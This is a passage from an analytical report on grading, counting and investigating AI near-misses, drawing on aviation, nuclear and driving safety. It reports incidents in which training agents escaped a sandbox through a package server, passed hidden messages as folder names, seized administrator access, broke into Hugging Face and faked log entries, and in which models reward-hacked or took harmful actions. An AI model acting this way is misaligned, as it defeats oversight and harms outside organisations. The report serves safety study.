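| E | Normal safety standards applied | 2 |

Board members must grade the risk of a collision and ignore the consequences it would have had. They must also grade what took place, without speculating about how things might have gone better or worse. A near-miss between two gliders would get the same grade as one between two full airliners that passed equally close in the same circumstances. The Board's grade therefore measures only how near the event came to an accident, whereas event risk classification combines this with how bad the accident would have been.

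This makes the grades easier to defend, because radar and witnesses can often establish where the aircraft were and what the pilots did. AI events seldom have a measure equivalent to the distance between aircraft. A form that an AI system submitted may have been about to reach a detective or may already have been deleted, and the transcript would look the same in both cases.

Category D is the part of the scale most needed for grading AI near-misses. The one D case in January involved an unmanned aircraft and a helicopter that the Board lists as unknown. Drone encounters are often hard to grade because one side's account may be missing. UK Airprox Board's *Analysis of Airprox in UK Airspace* covers 90 events in 2024 that involved drones and other unpiloted or unidentified objects. The Board can fully evaluate an event only when the drone's operator reports it or the Board traces the operator,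 and it had 16 such cases that year. In 15 of them, the pilot of the other aircraft never knew the drone was there.

Many organisations that AI agents reach are in that pilot's position. If a board graded AI events using only the developers' records, D would probably be its most common grade.

### An event tree for the Philadelphia tip

The nuclear method can be applied to the tip on a small scale, using invented probabilities because nobody has published real ones. Suppose a tip like this has a 30% chance of passing the spam filter, officers act on 10% of those that pass, and acting on one harms somebody 5% of the time.

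| What happens | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The filter stops the tip | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| The tip passes, but officers do not act | 0.3 × 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Officers act, and nobody is harmed | 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.95 | 0.0285 |
| Officers act, and somebody is harmed | 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.05 | 0.0015 |

The chance of harm is 0.0015, or about one in 670. A weaker filter that let through 90% of such tips would triple the chance to 0.0045, even though the model, its instructions and the message would be the same.

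All of these probabilities depend on how the recipient handles the message. The police could find out how their filter treats vague messages and how often officers follow up anonymous tips, but Anthropic could not get either number from its transcript. A more detailed lie would have been more likely to pass the filter, but Anthropic couldn't have said by how much. A nuclear plant's operator is much better placed to estimate such probabilities because it owns the pumps and generators in the tree and tests them regularly.

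The tree also needs an agreed definition of harm. The nuclear programme uses core damage as the end point for every event, but AI events have no common end point. If a detective's wasted time counts as harm, the figure for the tip rises from 0.0015 to 0.03. Even 0.0015 would be above the NRC's threshold for a significant precursor, but that threshold is for damage to a reactor core and doesn't apply to a police tip.

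In October, the police established that the filter had stopped the message. Entering that in the tree as a certainty would reduce the risk to zero, which is outcome bias. Under the NRC's convention, the filter keeps its ordinary chance of failing, and the grade stays at 0.0015. The police could make the grade more accurate by testing the filter. If they ran 100 similar messages through it and 90 got through, the grade should be 0.0045, even though nobody was harmed.

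### Barriers that fail together

Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps is safe only if each one is estimated given that the earlier steps happened. A grader might learn that officers act on a tenth of all tips and put 0.1 in the tree. But the tips that get past the filter are probably more convincing than average, and officers are more likely to act on convincing tips, so 0.1 is probably too low.

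A second invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of all false tips are polished and half are crude. Polished tips pass the filter 55% of the time and would persuade officers 18% of the time, while crude ones pass 5% of the time and would persuade officers 2% of the time. The average rates are still 0.3 for passing and 0.1 for persuading. But the share of tips that would do both rises from 0.03 to 0.05, which raises the chance of harm from 0.0015 to 0.0025.

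The error grows when barriers share a weakness. Suppose a developer has one model check another's work, and each misses 10% of dangerous outputs. Together they would miss 1% if their failures were independent. But if the checker is a copy of the same model, it may well accept the same bad reasoning. If it missed 80% of what the original missed, the pair would let through 8%.

Nuclear analysts face the same problem with identical pumps, which can fail together from a common cause. They have decades of records of such failures, and one purpose of the precursor programme is to improve how the NRC's risk models treat them. An AI developer would have to measure how often the two models fail together, for example by planting bad outputs and counting how many get past both.

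### The same error in many copies

Event risk classification grades a single event, not all events like it. This works for an airline, because a pilot who misreads a chart does so on one flight. When a model misreads a dosing table, every copy of it may misread that table, and hundreds of nurses could get the same wrong answer within a week. A grade based on one of those answers would then greatly understate the risk from the fault that caused them.

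Suppose a model sent 1,000 false tips to different police forces, each with the event tree's 0.0015 chance of causing harm. The expected number of tips that harm somebody is 1.5. If the tips' outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one causes harm is about 78%.

But if all the forces use the same filter software and the messages are nearly identical, the filter will probably stop all of them or none. There is then a 70% chance that it stops all 1,000 and a 30% chance that they all get through, in which case about five would be expected to do harm. The expected number of harmful messages is still 1.5, but the chance of any harm falls to about 30%, and the bad case is much worse. A developer that saw every message stopped could easily feel safe, but it would have learned almost nothing about whether the next batch would get through.

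Graders could deal with this by giving the event one grade and the fault another. The event's grade would help the recipient decide how urgently to check its records. The fault's grade would depend on how many copies of the model were running, how often they met similar tasks, and how quickly the developer could change them all. AI has an advantage over aviation here, since a developer can often correct every copy it hosts within a day, while retraining every pilot takes far longer.

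### Who gives the grade

At present, the developer usually grades its own events, and it has reasons to grade them low. A high grade may mean a report to a regulator, a delayed release or an awkward conversation with the colleagues who built the test. Under SB 53's deception category, a developer's own grade can decide whether it has to report. These incentives can bias the results even if nobody lies. When no one has measured the barriers, a grader can choose 0.1 or 0.5 in good faith, and 0.1 is less likely to have those consequences.

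Some people inside a company have the opposite incentive, because a safety team may get more staff if its cases look serious. A developer's own researchers can also overturn a reassuring first interpretation, as Anthropic's researchers did with the replays. Still, outsiders can't tell from a published grade which group prevailed.

Both older fields separate grading from the people with the most to lose. The NRC's governing commission told its staff to keep the analysis of events independent of licensing. A second analyst reviews the evaluation of every potential precursor, whether or not the event crosses the threshold. The plant's operator then has 30 days to comment on any event graded as a precursor.

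The UK Airprox Board's *Terms of Reference and Guidance for Members, Advisors and Observers* (2025) lists 17 disciplines from which the Board draws its members, including airline flying, gliding, paragliding, drones and military air traffic control. If the Board is split and its chair calls a vote, each discipline gets one vote, however many members it has present. The final report records the arguments on both sides. The people involved can correct facts in the draft, but the Board won't negotiate a grade because they dislike it. The Board has no legal powers, and its authority depends on professional respect.

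A similar board for AI would need both people who know models and people who know the recipients' barriers. For the tip, a retired homicide detective could have estimated much better than an engineer how often officers act on anonymous messages. For the wrong dose, the board would want a hospital pharmacist. It could not keep such experts on hand for every field where AI is used, but it could call them in as advisers, as the Airprox Board does.

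A review board would have trouble keeping up with the number of cases. The UK Airprox Board assesses 20 to 25 cases in a day-long monthly meeting, or roughly 20 minutes each, after its staff have spent weeks assembling the facts. It assessed 298 cases from 2024 this way. A large AI developer might produce that many borderline events in a month, so a board would need something like the NRC's checklist to screen out most of them first. Whoever wrote the checklist would then have considerable influence over the results.

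### Ranges in place of single figures

A grade of 0.0015 looks more exact than it is. For the tip, a grader might put the chance of passing the filter between 0.05 and 0.9, the chance that officers act between 0.02 and 0.3, and the chance that acting harms someone between 0.01 and 0.1 (these figures are also invented). Multiplying the low ends gives 0.00001, and multiplying the high ends gives 0.027, which is 2,700 times as large.

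The range somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because all three figures are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but it shows which figure to check first. The filter contributes the most uncertainty, a factor of 18, and is also the easiest barrier to test. If the police found that 30% of such messages pass the filter, the top of the range would fall to 0.009 and the ratio of top to bottom would shrink to 150. Similarly, NRC analysts rerun a model with different assumptions to see which ones change the grade.

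Broad bands also make grading easier. Each of the NRC's middle colour bands, white and yellow, covers a factor of ten, so an analyst needs only the right order of magnitude. An AI grader who can't estimate that should publish the bands for both the top and the bottom of the range, because a developer that publishes only one will probably choose the bottom.

### A default grade for events nobody followed up

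Category D is an accurate label, but letting AI companies use it freely would create a bad incentive. The UK Airprox Board counts only A and B as "risk-bearing", so that figure excludes D cases. This does little harm when D is rare. But a developer that never contacted any recipients could put nearly all of its events in D and report almost none as risk-bearing.

Graders could instead give every event that nobody has followed up a cautious grade, and lower it only on evidence. They might assume that any automatic barrier on the recipient's side failed unless somebody has asked about it, and use standard figures for the human steps. The tip's grade would then have started at 1 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005. It would have dropped to 0.0015 once the police had tested their filter and found that it stopped 70% of such messages.

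Under this rule, a developer that wants a lower grade has to call the recipient, whereas a duty to report only harm discourages the call. A developer could still game the default. If Anthropic suspected that officers in Philadelphia acted on half of their tips, it would expect the call to raise the grade to 0.0075 and might leave the default in place. The default therefore has to be high enough that the actual grade would seldom be higher, or follow-up has to be compulsory above a certain grade.

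If the default grade is too high, however, every event looks urgent and graders still can't tell which ones are. Asking first what harm is most credible would exempt many events from the high default. If an agent buys eggs without permission, the event can keep a low grade whether or not anyone checks with the shop. If an agent writes to a police force, changes a medical record or runs commands on a stranger's server, the event should keep the cautious grade until someone on the receiving end has checked what happened. The record should also mark the grade as a default, so that nobody later mistakes an assumption for a finding.

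## Estimating how often near-misses lead to harm

A grade describes the danger of one event. Regulators and insurers also need to know how often near-misses lead to harm, because 1,000 reports a year are a much bigger problem if 900 of those events hurt somebody than if two did. Nobody has measured this for AI. In workplace safety, people have quoted the same ratio since 1931, which is one major injury and 29 minor injuries for every 300 accidents without injury.

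### Heinrich's ratio

The figures come from H. W. Heinrich, a pioneer of accident prevention in American industry. He thought that minor injuries were the most valuable clues to what causes accidents, and many safety managers concluded that reducing minor accidents would reduce serious injuries in proportion. The ratio is still a teaching tool. The graphic in the U.S. Air Force's *Too many incidents* presents the 300 as near-misses that will lead to the injuries.

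Nobody can check where Heinrich's figures came from. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, compared the four editions of Heinrich's book. The first three describe the source only as a "most interesting and absorbing study", and the fourth, published 28 years after the first, calls it a study of over 5,000 cases. The original data are lost, and even the co-author of a fifth edition had only the earlier editions to work from. Manuele doubts that the database existed. To get the ratio from 5,000 cases, Heinrich would have needed files on about 4,500 accidents without injury, and companies rarely kept such files.

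Heinrich also changed what the ratio applied to, without explaining why. In the first edition, all 330 accidents had the same cause. In the second they were of the same kind, and in the third they also involved the same person. Taken literally, the later wording implies that a construction worker who steps backwards through a hole on the tenth floor has a ten-in-eleven chance of being unhurt.

Heinrich also defined "major injury" broadly. He counted any case reported to an insurer or a state compensation office, which included almost everything beyond first aid. Manuele describes a safety director who thought that a year with one death and 30 injuries requiring time off work had confirmed the ratio, but Heinrich would have counted all 31 as major injuries.

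### Whether small accidents predict large ones

The ratio could be badly sourced and still roughly right. If it were fixed, minor and serious injuries would rise and fall by the same percentage, but they did not in American insurance data cited by Manuele. Between 1999 and 2003, the reduction in workers' compensation claims of $10,000 to $50,000 was about a third of the reduction in claims under $2,000, and the reduction in claims above $50,000 was about a fifth. The cost of a claim is a crude measure of how badly somebody was hurt. The expensive claims also fell somewhat, so the data are stronger evidence against a fixed ratio than against any connection between minor and serious injuries.

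Fatal accidents also seem to have partly different causes from non-fatal ones. *Fatal and non-fatal occupational accidents* used investigations at the scene to compare 20 fatal accidents with 79 other serious ones, and found differences in both the type of accident and the factors behind it. Twenty fatal accidents are too few for a firm conclusion. But the comparison accidents were all serious, and near-misses probably differ from fatal accidents at least as much.

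The best evidence for Heinrich's view comes from a much larger study, *Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle* (2018), which followed more than 25,000 workplaces over 13 years. Workplaces with more minor incidents were more likely to have a death, and the more severe the incidents, the better they predicted one. However, whether the results formed a triangle depended on how the researchers divided incidents by severity. The study also tested only whether the numbers of minor incidents and deaths were correlated, not whether they had the same causes. A badly run workplace may have more of both, in which case preventing minor incidents wouldn't necessarily prevent deaths.

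Krause, a prominent figure in behaviour-based safety, gave The Safety Mag an example that helps reconcile these findings. One worker falls off a railcar and gets a bruise, and another gets the same bruise by bumping into somebody in a hallway. The injury statistics are identical, but only the first worker could easily have died. The trade magazine ISHN cites a review in which about 20% of injury cases could have been serious or fatal. A ratio calculated from those cases would probably predict deaths better than one that included injuries like the hallway bruise.

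AI near-misses are at least as mixed. A developer could halve its total number of near-misses by stopping its agents from buying groceries without permission, yet do nothing about agents that run commands on strangers' servers. So there is little reason to expect a single ratio of near-misses to harm for AI, and anyone who calculates one should do it separately for each kind of event.

### A thousand near-misses, a hundred known outcomes

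Even for one kind of event, missing outcomes make the calculation difficult. Suppose a developer has recorded 1,000 similar near-misses and later learned how 100 of them ended. Two of those harmed somebody, so they are now classed as harm events. The developer does not know how the other 900 ended.

The rate of harm is 0.2% (2 in 1,000) if all 900 events with unknown outcomes were harmless, and 90.2% (902 in 1,000) if they all did harm. The developer can't narrow this range without further assumptions. It could truthfully announce "two known cases of harm in 1,000 events", but many readers would take that as a rate of 0.2%, which is only the bottom of the range.

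If the 100 known outcomes are a random sample of the 1,000, the best estimate of the harm rate is 2 ÷ 100, or 2%, which means about 20 harmful events in all. To show how far chance could have shifted this estimate, the developer could report it with the standard 95% interval, which runs from about 0.2% to 7%. At a true rate of 7%, a sample of 100 would contain two or fewer harmful events only about 2.5% of the time. At 0.24%, the lower end of the interval before rounding, it would contain two or more about 2.5% of the time.

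Known outcomes are rarely a random sample, though. The developer may know about them because a victim complained, a newspaper ran a story or the recipient was easy to reach. If harmful events are ten times as likely as harmless ones to become known, the developer can correct for this by dividing the two known harmful events by ten and leaving the 98 harmless ones unchanged. The rate is then 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 98), or about 0.2%. That is about two harmful events in the whole 1,000, so the developer has already found nearly all of them.

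If harmful events are ten times *less* likely to come to light, we multiply the two by ten instead, which gives a rate of 20 ÷ (20 + 98), or about 17%. There would then be roughly 170 harmful events, and the developer would know of two.

| Assumption about the 100 known outcomes | Harmful events in 1,000 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 to 902 | 0.2% to 90.2% |
| Random sample | About 20 | 2% |
| Harmful events ten times as likely to come to light | About 2 | 0.2% |
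| Harmful events ten times less likely to come to light | About 170 | 17% |

Chance adds more uncertainty to each corrected figure. Applying the same correction to the ends of the 95% interval gives about 2% to 43% for the last row.

Either kind of bias is plausible. Harm attracts attention when it is dramatic and the AI's part is obvious, as when a user injures somebody after a long conversation with a chatbot. It tends to stay hidden when the victim doesn't know that an AI was involved, as would have happened if the false Philadelphia tip had led the police to question somebody. The developer couldn't determine which correction to use by collecting more data of the same kind, because 20 harmful events among 1,000 known outcomes would be equally consistent with both biases.

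### When nobody has found any harm

Developers more often report that they know of no harm. Zero known cases can still help estimate the rate if somebody has checked enough outcomes. Suppose investigators check 300 randomly chosen events and find no harm in any of them. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when *p* ≈ 1%, so if the rate were above 1%, investigators would find no harm less than one time in 20.

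After *n* checks without a harmful case, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of harm is about 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The bound is about 3% after 100 such checks and 0.1% after 3,000.

The *n* includes only events whose outcomes somebody checked. A developer with 1,000 near-misses, no known harm and no follow-up has an *n* of zero, so the rule gives it no upper bound. Even thorough investigations may not support strong conclusions if they cover few events. The UK's AI Security Institute has found no harm resulting from the ten test runs in which agents acted against real people or organisations. For ten events, the rule gives a bound that is a little too high, but the exact calculation still gives an upper bound of 26%.

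That bound also assumes the ten runs were independent, which they were not. Similarly, if one spam filter stops 300 nearly identical messages, that is closer to one clean check than to 300 independent ones.

### What else a count hides

The example so far covers only harm per near-miss. Judging how dangerous the system is also requires the number of runs in which a near-miss could have happened. If 2% of the 1,000 near-misses led to harm, there was one harmful event per 50,000 runs if the system ran a million times, or one per five million if it ran 100 million times. A developer whose near-misses double while its usage triples has become safer per run, though its customers as a group face more near-misses.

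The count of near-misses also changes when monitoring improves. Suppose the developer installs a more sensitive monitor, which finds another 1,000 events the following year that the old one would have missed. Most of these are milder, and only two lead to harm. If the older kind of event continues at 1,000 a year, with 20 leading to harm, the apparent rate of harm falls from 2% to 1.1% (22 in 2,000). Near-misses appear to have doubled in number and become about half as dangerous, although the models' behavior hasn't changed. To compare the two years, the developer would have to run the new monitor over the old transcripts.

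Duplicate reports cause smaller errors in the total but can cause large ones in the rate, because harmful events are rare and more people report them. Suppose a hospital and a software firm each reported one of the two harmful cases in the example, but both reports describe the same patient. The developer then has one harmful event among 99, and the estimate drops from 2% to about 1%. Removing names from reports makes duplicates easier to miss, since an analyst may be able to match reports only by date and type of error.

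But overlapping reports can also help estimate how many events nobody reported. Suppose recipients independently report 50 events of the kind the developer looks for, and only ten of them are among the developer's 1,000. The developer has found 20% of the recipients' events. If it has found the same share of all events, the true total is about 5,000. Ecologists use this method to count animals. The estimate is too low when the same conspicuous events end up on both lists, because the developer then seems to have found a larger share than it has. The calculation also requires accurately identifying which reports describe the same event. Aviation has several overlapping reporting systems, and Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife strikes on commercial aircraft get reported. There is no comparable estimate for AI.

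Finally, developers replace their models every few months, and old outcomes may not apply to the new ones. If 60 of the 100 known outcomes came from a model since withdrawn, only 40 remain for the current one. With one harmful event among those 40, the estimate is 2.5%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 13%. Combining the outcomes from both models narrows the interval but assumes that the new model is no better or worse. That assumption is easier to defend for what happens after the model acts, because a police force will probably handle each false tip as it did before, even if the new model sends fewer of them.

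### Driving, where sensors record both

Road-safety researchers have solved the problem of missing outcomes, at least on a small scale. *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study* (Dingus, Klauer and colleagues, 2006) fitted 100 cars around Washington, DC, with radar, motion sensors and cameras covering five views, and recorded about two million miles of ordinary driving. It defined a near-crash as an event in which somebody had to brake or swerve close to the limits of the vehicle to avoid a crash. The equipment recorded both crashes and near-crashes, so nobody had to report an event or trace its outcome.

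The cars had 82 crashes, and only 15 of them reached the police. In police records, then, more than four-fifths of the crashes would have been missing. The researchers had complete data on 69 crashes, 761 near-crashes and 8,295 less serious incidents. That is 11 near-crashes and 120 lesser incidents for each crash, but the ratio varied widely with the kind of conflict:

| Conflict with | Crashes | Near-crashes | Near-crashes per crash |
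|---|---|---|---|
| No other vehicle | 24 | 48 | 2 |
| Vehicle ahead | 15 | 380 | 25 |
| Vehicle behind | 12 | 70 | 6 |
| Object or obstacle | 9 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Vehicle in the next lane | 1 | 115 | 115 |
| All types, including others | 69 | 761 | 11 |

The overall ratio would give about ten crashes for conflicts with vehicles in the next lane, but there was only one. It would give about half a crash for conflicts with objects and obstacles, but there were nine.

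The ratio also depends on what counts as a crash. More than half of the 69 crashes were light contacts or tyre strikes that nobody reported to the police. The ratio is 63 near-crashes per crash if only the 12 crashes reported to the police are counted, and 152 if only the five that set off an airbag or injured somebody are counted. Heinrich's "major injury" had the same problem, but here readers can see the categories and recalculate.

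Crashes also happened in different situations from near-crashes. In all 14 crashes where a driver ran into the vehicle ahead, that vehicle had stopped. In most near-crashes with a vehicle ahead, that vehicle was still moving, usually slowing down. If crashes had followed the same pattern as near-crashes, the chance of all 14 involving a stopped vehicle would have been less than one in 100,000. A safety team that studied only the near-crashes could easily have focused on the wrong situation.

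Dingus and colleagues tested Heinrich's triangle on these rear-end conflicts. They estimated 8.7 crashes (95% interval 4.4 to 13) and about 214 near-crashes per million miles. Given the uncertainty in the crash rate alone, there could be 17 to 48 near-crashes for each crash. They considered the approach promising but wanted more data before using near-crashes to predict crashes. A year of recording 100 cars had produced too few crashes for a precise ratio, even with no outcomes missing.

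### Whether near-crashes predict crashes

In *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010) compared drivers in the same recordings and found that each additional near-crash went with a 23% higher expected number of crashes. The ratio of crashes to near-crashes varied with traffic density, road alignment and road surface condition, but did not differ significantly by sex, age group, weather or lighting. With fewer than 70 crashes to study, the researchers could easily have missed some real differences.

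They found no evidence that crashes and near-crashes have different causal mechanisms, though they could test this only indirectly, by comparing how often factors such as distraction were present. The clearest difference was in the driver's reaction. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, drivers reacted in every near-crash but in only 36% of the crashes. This is partly a matter of definition, since an event counts as a near-crash only if somebody has to take evasive action. Even so, it supports the idea that a late barrier, such as the driver's reaction, often separates near-crashes from crashes.

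Guo and colleagues also added near-crashes to crashes when estimating how much factors such as drowsiness raise the risk. The additional events made the estimates more precise, but the estimates were always lower than those from crashes alone. They concluded that near-crashes are useful for identifying dangerous factors when a study has too few crashes, as long as readers treat the results as minimum estimates.

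If AI near-misses behave like those in driving, a developer could use them to find out which conditions are dangerous before it knows how dangerous they are. But without data on outcomes, the developer can't tell whether its near-misses understate or overstate a risk. Researchers could determine this for driving only because they also had data on crashes.

The closest AI equivalent to an instrumented car may be an agent that works entirely inside one company's systems. A firm that uses an agent to maintain its own databases can record both the deletions that a permission check stopped and those that destroyed data, and could calculate the ratio of near-misses to harmful deletions. Researchers would still have to be careful about applying that ratio to agents that send messages to strangers.

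### What American regulators collect on automated vehicles

Self-driving cars already carry the sensors to record near-crashes, but federal rules don't require companies to report them. Under the rules in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice from the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, named companies must report a crash involving fully automated driving or advanced driver assistance within five days if it involves a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or a collision with someone such as a pedestrian or cyclist. For fully automated vehicles, companies must also report a crash within five days if a vehicle needs towing, and must report many less serious crashes monthly.

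In that May 2026 notice, NHTSA declined to require near-miss reports, because they would add to companies' workload. It also declined to collect total mileage. NHTSA describes the programme as an early-warning system for defects, not a way to compare companies, and it can ask for mileage during an investigation. That is a reasonable use of crash reports, but it leaves the public database without the mileage needed to calculate crash rates.

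The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives two figures that readers could easily but wrongly combine into a plausible-looking crash rate. One is the 927 crashes reported to NHTSA in the previous 12 months, which cover many companies across the country. The other is the 61.5 million miles that a single robotaxi company, Waymo, drove in California over a different period, from 2023 to the third quarter of 2025.

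NHTSA has also changed what companies must report. It added a $1,000 damage threshold for some minor crashes, so totals from before and after the change aren't directly comparable. It dropped most duplicate reports, which makes counting easier. It also stopped requiring reports for months without crashes. This saves paperwork, but outsiders can no longer tell whether a company that sends nothing had no crashes or failed to report them.

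California used to collect data closer to near-misses. Companies testing automated vehicles had to report each "disengagement", when the automated system switched off or a test driver took over for safety. The *Final Statement of Reasons* from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says the agency dropped these reports because they gave no "meaningful safety insights". The reports included precautionary and routine interventions, so a company with cautious test drivers could look worse than one whose drivers waited until the last moment. The DMV also notes that the reports left out vehicles operating under deployment permits, so they covered testing but not the commercial service the public rides in.

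Since April 2026, California's rules have required companies to report more specific events, along with the miles driven. One is an "immobilization", when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away. According to the California State Assembly, the department had previously learned of these only from social media and news reports. Another is hard braking during tests, which companies must report if a vehicle on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour slows by at least 3 metres per second while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Companies must also report when a test driver takes over because of a system failure.

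The braking rule has an advantage over disengagements because a computer can apply it without knowing what the driver was thinking or whether anyone was nearly hurt. It will count some sensible stops for children and miss some dangerous swerves. AI developers could define events in the same way, for example as an agent sending a form to any address outside an approved list. If they divided the number of events by the number of runs, they could compare near-miss rates with one another. They would still need data on outcomes to know how many of those near-misses led to harm.

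### What a small random follow-up would add

The developer in the example can greatly narrow its range of 0.2% to 90.2% without tracing all 900 unknown outcomes. Suppose it picks 100 at random, contacts the recipients and finds that three events led to harm. The estimate for the 900 is then 3%, or 27 harmful events, with a 95% interval of about 0.6% to 8.5%, or 6 to 77 events. Adding the two harmful events it already knew about gives 29 in 1,000, or 2.9%, with a range of 0.8% to 7.9%.

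The random sample is also a check on the outcomes that came to light by themselves. Of those, 2% were harmful, compared with 3% of the random sample, so there is no sign of a large bias. If 17 of the random 100 had been harmful, the developer would know that its usual sources were missing most of the harm.

The number of outcomes to trace depends on the precision the developer needs. The standard formula is *n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*², where *p* is the expected rate and *d* is the acceptable margin of error. For an expected rate of 2% and a margin of two percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.0004, or about 188. Because there are only 900 events, the developer can divide this by 1 + 187/900 to get about 156. At an hour per case, one person could trace them in about four weeks. A margin of one point would require about 410 cases. The formula is rough when harm is this rare,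 so the developer should use it for planning and calculate an exact interval from the results.

To show that the rate is below some level, a developer can get a quicker answer from the rule of three. Ruling out a rate of 2% or more takes about 150 checks that all find no harm. But even if the systems are fairly safe, with a true rate of 0.5%, a sample of 150 has slightly more than an even chance of containing at least one harmful event. A developer that promises in advance to publish the result can't keep drawing new samples until one contains no harm.

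It also makes sense to check the most dangerous kinds of event more thoroughly. Suppose 50 of the 900 involved medical records or messages to the police. The developer could trace all 50 and a random 100 of the other 850. If it found five harmful events among the 50 and one among the 100, it would count the five once each and multiply the one by 8.5, because each event in the random sample represents 8.5 of the 850. Adding the two it already knew about gives an estimated 15.5 harmful events, or about 1.6% of the 1,000. Dividing the six harmful events by the 150 traced would give 4%, which is too high because the developer checked a larger share of the dangerous events.

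Missing answers can make the estimate much less precise. Suppose the developer draws 100 events, traces only 80 and finds three harmful ones. The 20 it couldn't trace might all have been harmless or all harmful, so the sample is consistent with anything from 3% to 23%, even before allowing for chance. Drawing 200 events instead wouldn't narrow that range if a fifth still went untraced. The developer would learn more by spending the extra time on the 20 recipients who hadn't answered.

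## Investigating near-misses and checking that the lessons are used

Following up a random sample of a developer's near-misses might show that 3% hurt somebody, but not why the model acted as it did. To learn why, investigators have to choose individual events, preserve the evidence, reconstruct what happened and find the causes. Someone then has to fix the causes, test the fixes and tell others who may have the same fault. Shortly before its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI investigated a smaller event and made repairs, and agents were back on the internet within two days.

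### OpenAI's earlier warnings

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026 describes the earlier events. In May, agents in training that could not reach the files they needed began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, the JFrog product that OpenAI used to supply them with software packages. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, which they were forbidden to do. An internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the notes.

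On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, the hacking test, and saw that agents were using Artifactory to pass messages and move through the network. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

Artifactory crashed late on 4 July. Responders then found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the system offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they had used. It brought a rebuilt version online early on 6 July and resumed its hacking tests the next day.

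At first the repair seemed to work, because three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt system failed. But about 47 hours after the rebuild, an agent reached a public website by another route through Artifactory. Agents soon set up a new message board by writing messages as folder names. The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July.

OpenAI had closed particular holes but had not removed what led the agents to look for more. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Some of those may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

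An organisation that investigates only its highest-graded events would probably have passed over the May notes, since an agent asking for a missing file looks trivial. It should also investigate behaviour it hasn't seen before and minor events that keep recurring. Investigating a few randomly chosen low-graded events would show whether important events are being graded too low.

### Preserving the evidence

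Investigators should save at least the following:

- the exact version of the model, because a developer may change a model without changing its name;
- its instructions, settings, tools and permissions;
- the full transcript, including the model's reasoning;
- the test software, any alerts and a record of what staff did about them;
- the recipient's logs, with the time zone noted.

They should also keep copies where the agent can't reach them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), three outside researchers invited by OpenAI describe using a copy of the message board that dated from 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the machines that held the board. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out.

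More than 7% of the reviewed transcripts contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. These fakes were small experiments and easy to spot. OpenAI wrote that no such attempt it had seen affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both statements may be true if they concern different copies of the logs, but an investigator would need to know which copy to trust.

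Containing an incident can also make evidence inaccessible. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model mainly responsible for the breach. This was sensible, but it meant that Wijk and colleagues could not run the model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Keeping a sealed copy on an isolated machine might have contained the model while still allowing experiments.

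Deployers and cloud companies may hold some of the records. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop wanted contracts to cover evidence, audits and incident notification, according to ExecutiveGov. Those terms have to be in place before anything goes wrong, because a company that fears a lawsuit is unlikely to agree to them afterwards.

### Why a rerun may end differently

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same model with the same instructions can act differently the second time. The longer the run, the more likely a difference becomes. If each of 1,000 steps has a 99.8% chance of matching the original, the whole run has about a 14% chance of matching.

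The agent's surroundings also change between the event and the rerun. A web page that failed to load may now load, or its owner may have fixed the flaw the agent exploited. At OpenAI, each agent on the message board was responding to some of the roughly 1,200 others, so rerunning one agent alone would leave out much of what influenced it.

Investigators rerun an event many times, preferably from just before the important decision, and report how often it recurs. A few failed attempts to reproduce it prove little. By the rule of three, they would need about 300 reruns without the event to rule out a rate above 1%.

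Testing a fix also takes repeated runs. Anthropic built a simulation of the exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This is a large improvement, but the problem remains. The newer models also acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% rate may not apply to the real internet.

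Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's habit of explaining away evidence that its targets were real. More alignment training reduced the habit in a separate test, so such training may account for some of the improvement. Without a known cause, though, it is hard to predict whether the next model will have the same fault.

### Company investigators and invited outsiders

A company can usually start an investigation fastest, and it knows its own systems. OpenAI published its 37-page report 36 days after disclosing the breach. Its researchers searched old training runs, which few outsiders could have done, and found that cheating had sometimes earned the models rewards and had become more common as training went on.

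The report explains much less about the people involved. It records what the on-call staff advised in June but not why. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and said it was still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and agreed with the company on seven questions to answer. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period they could examine as 7 to 13 July. The researchers write that it began on 26 June, though nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. Either way, the period began after the May warning, so their report could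 not explain why that warning had no effect.

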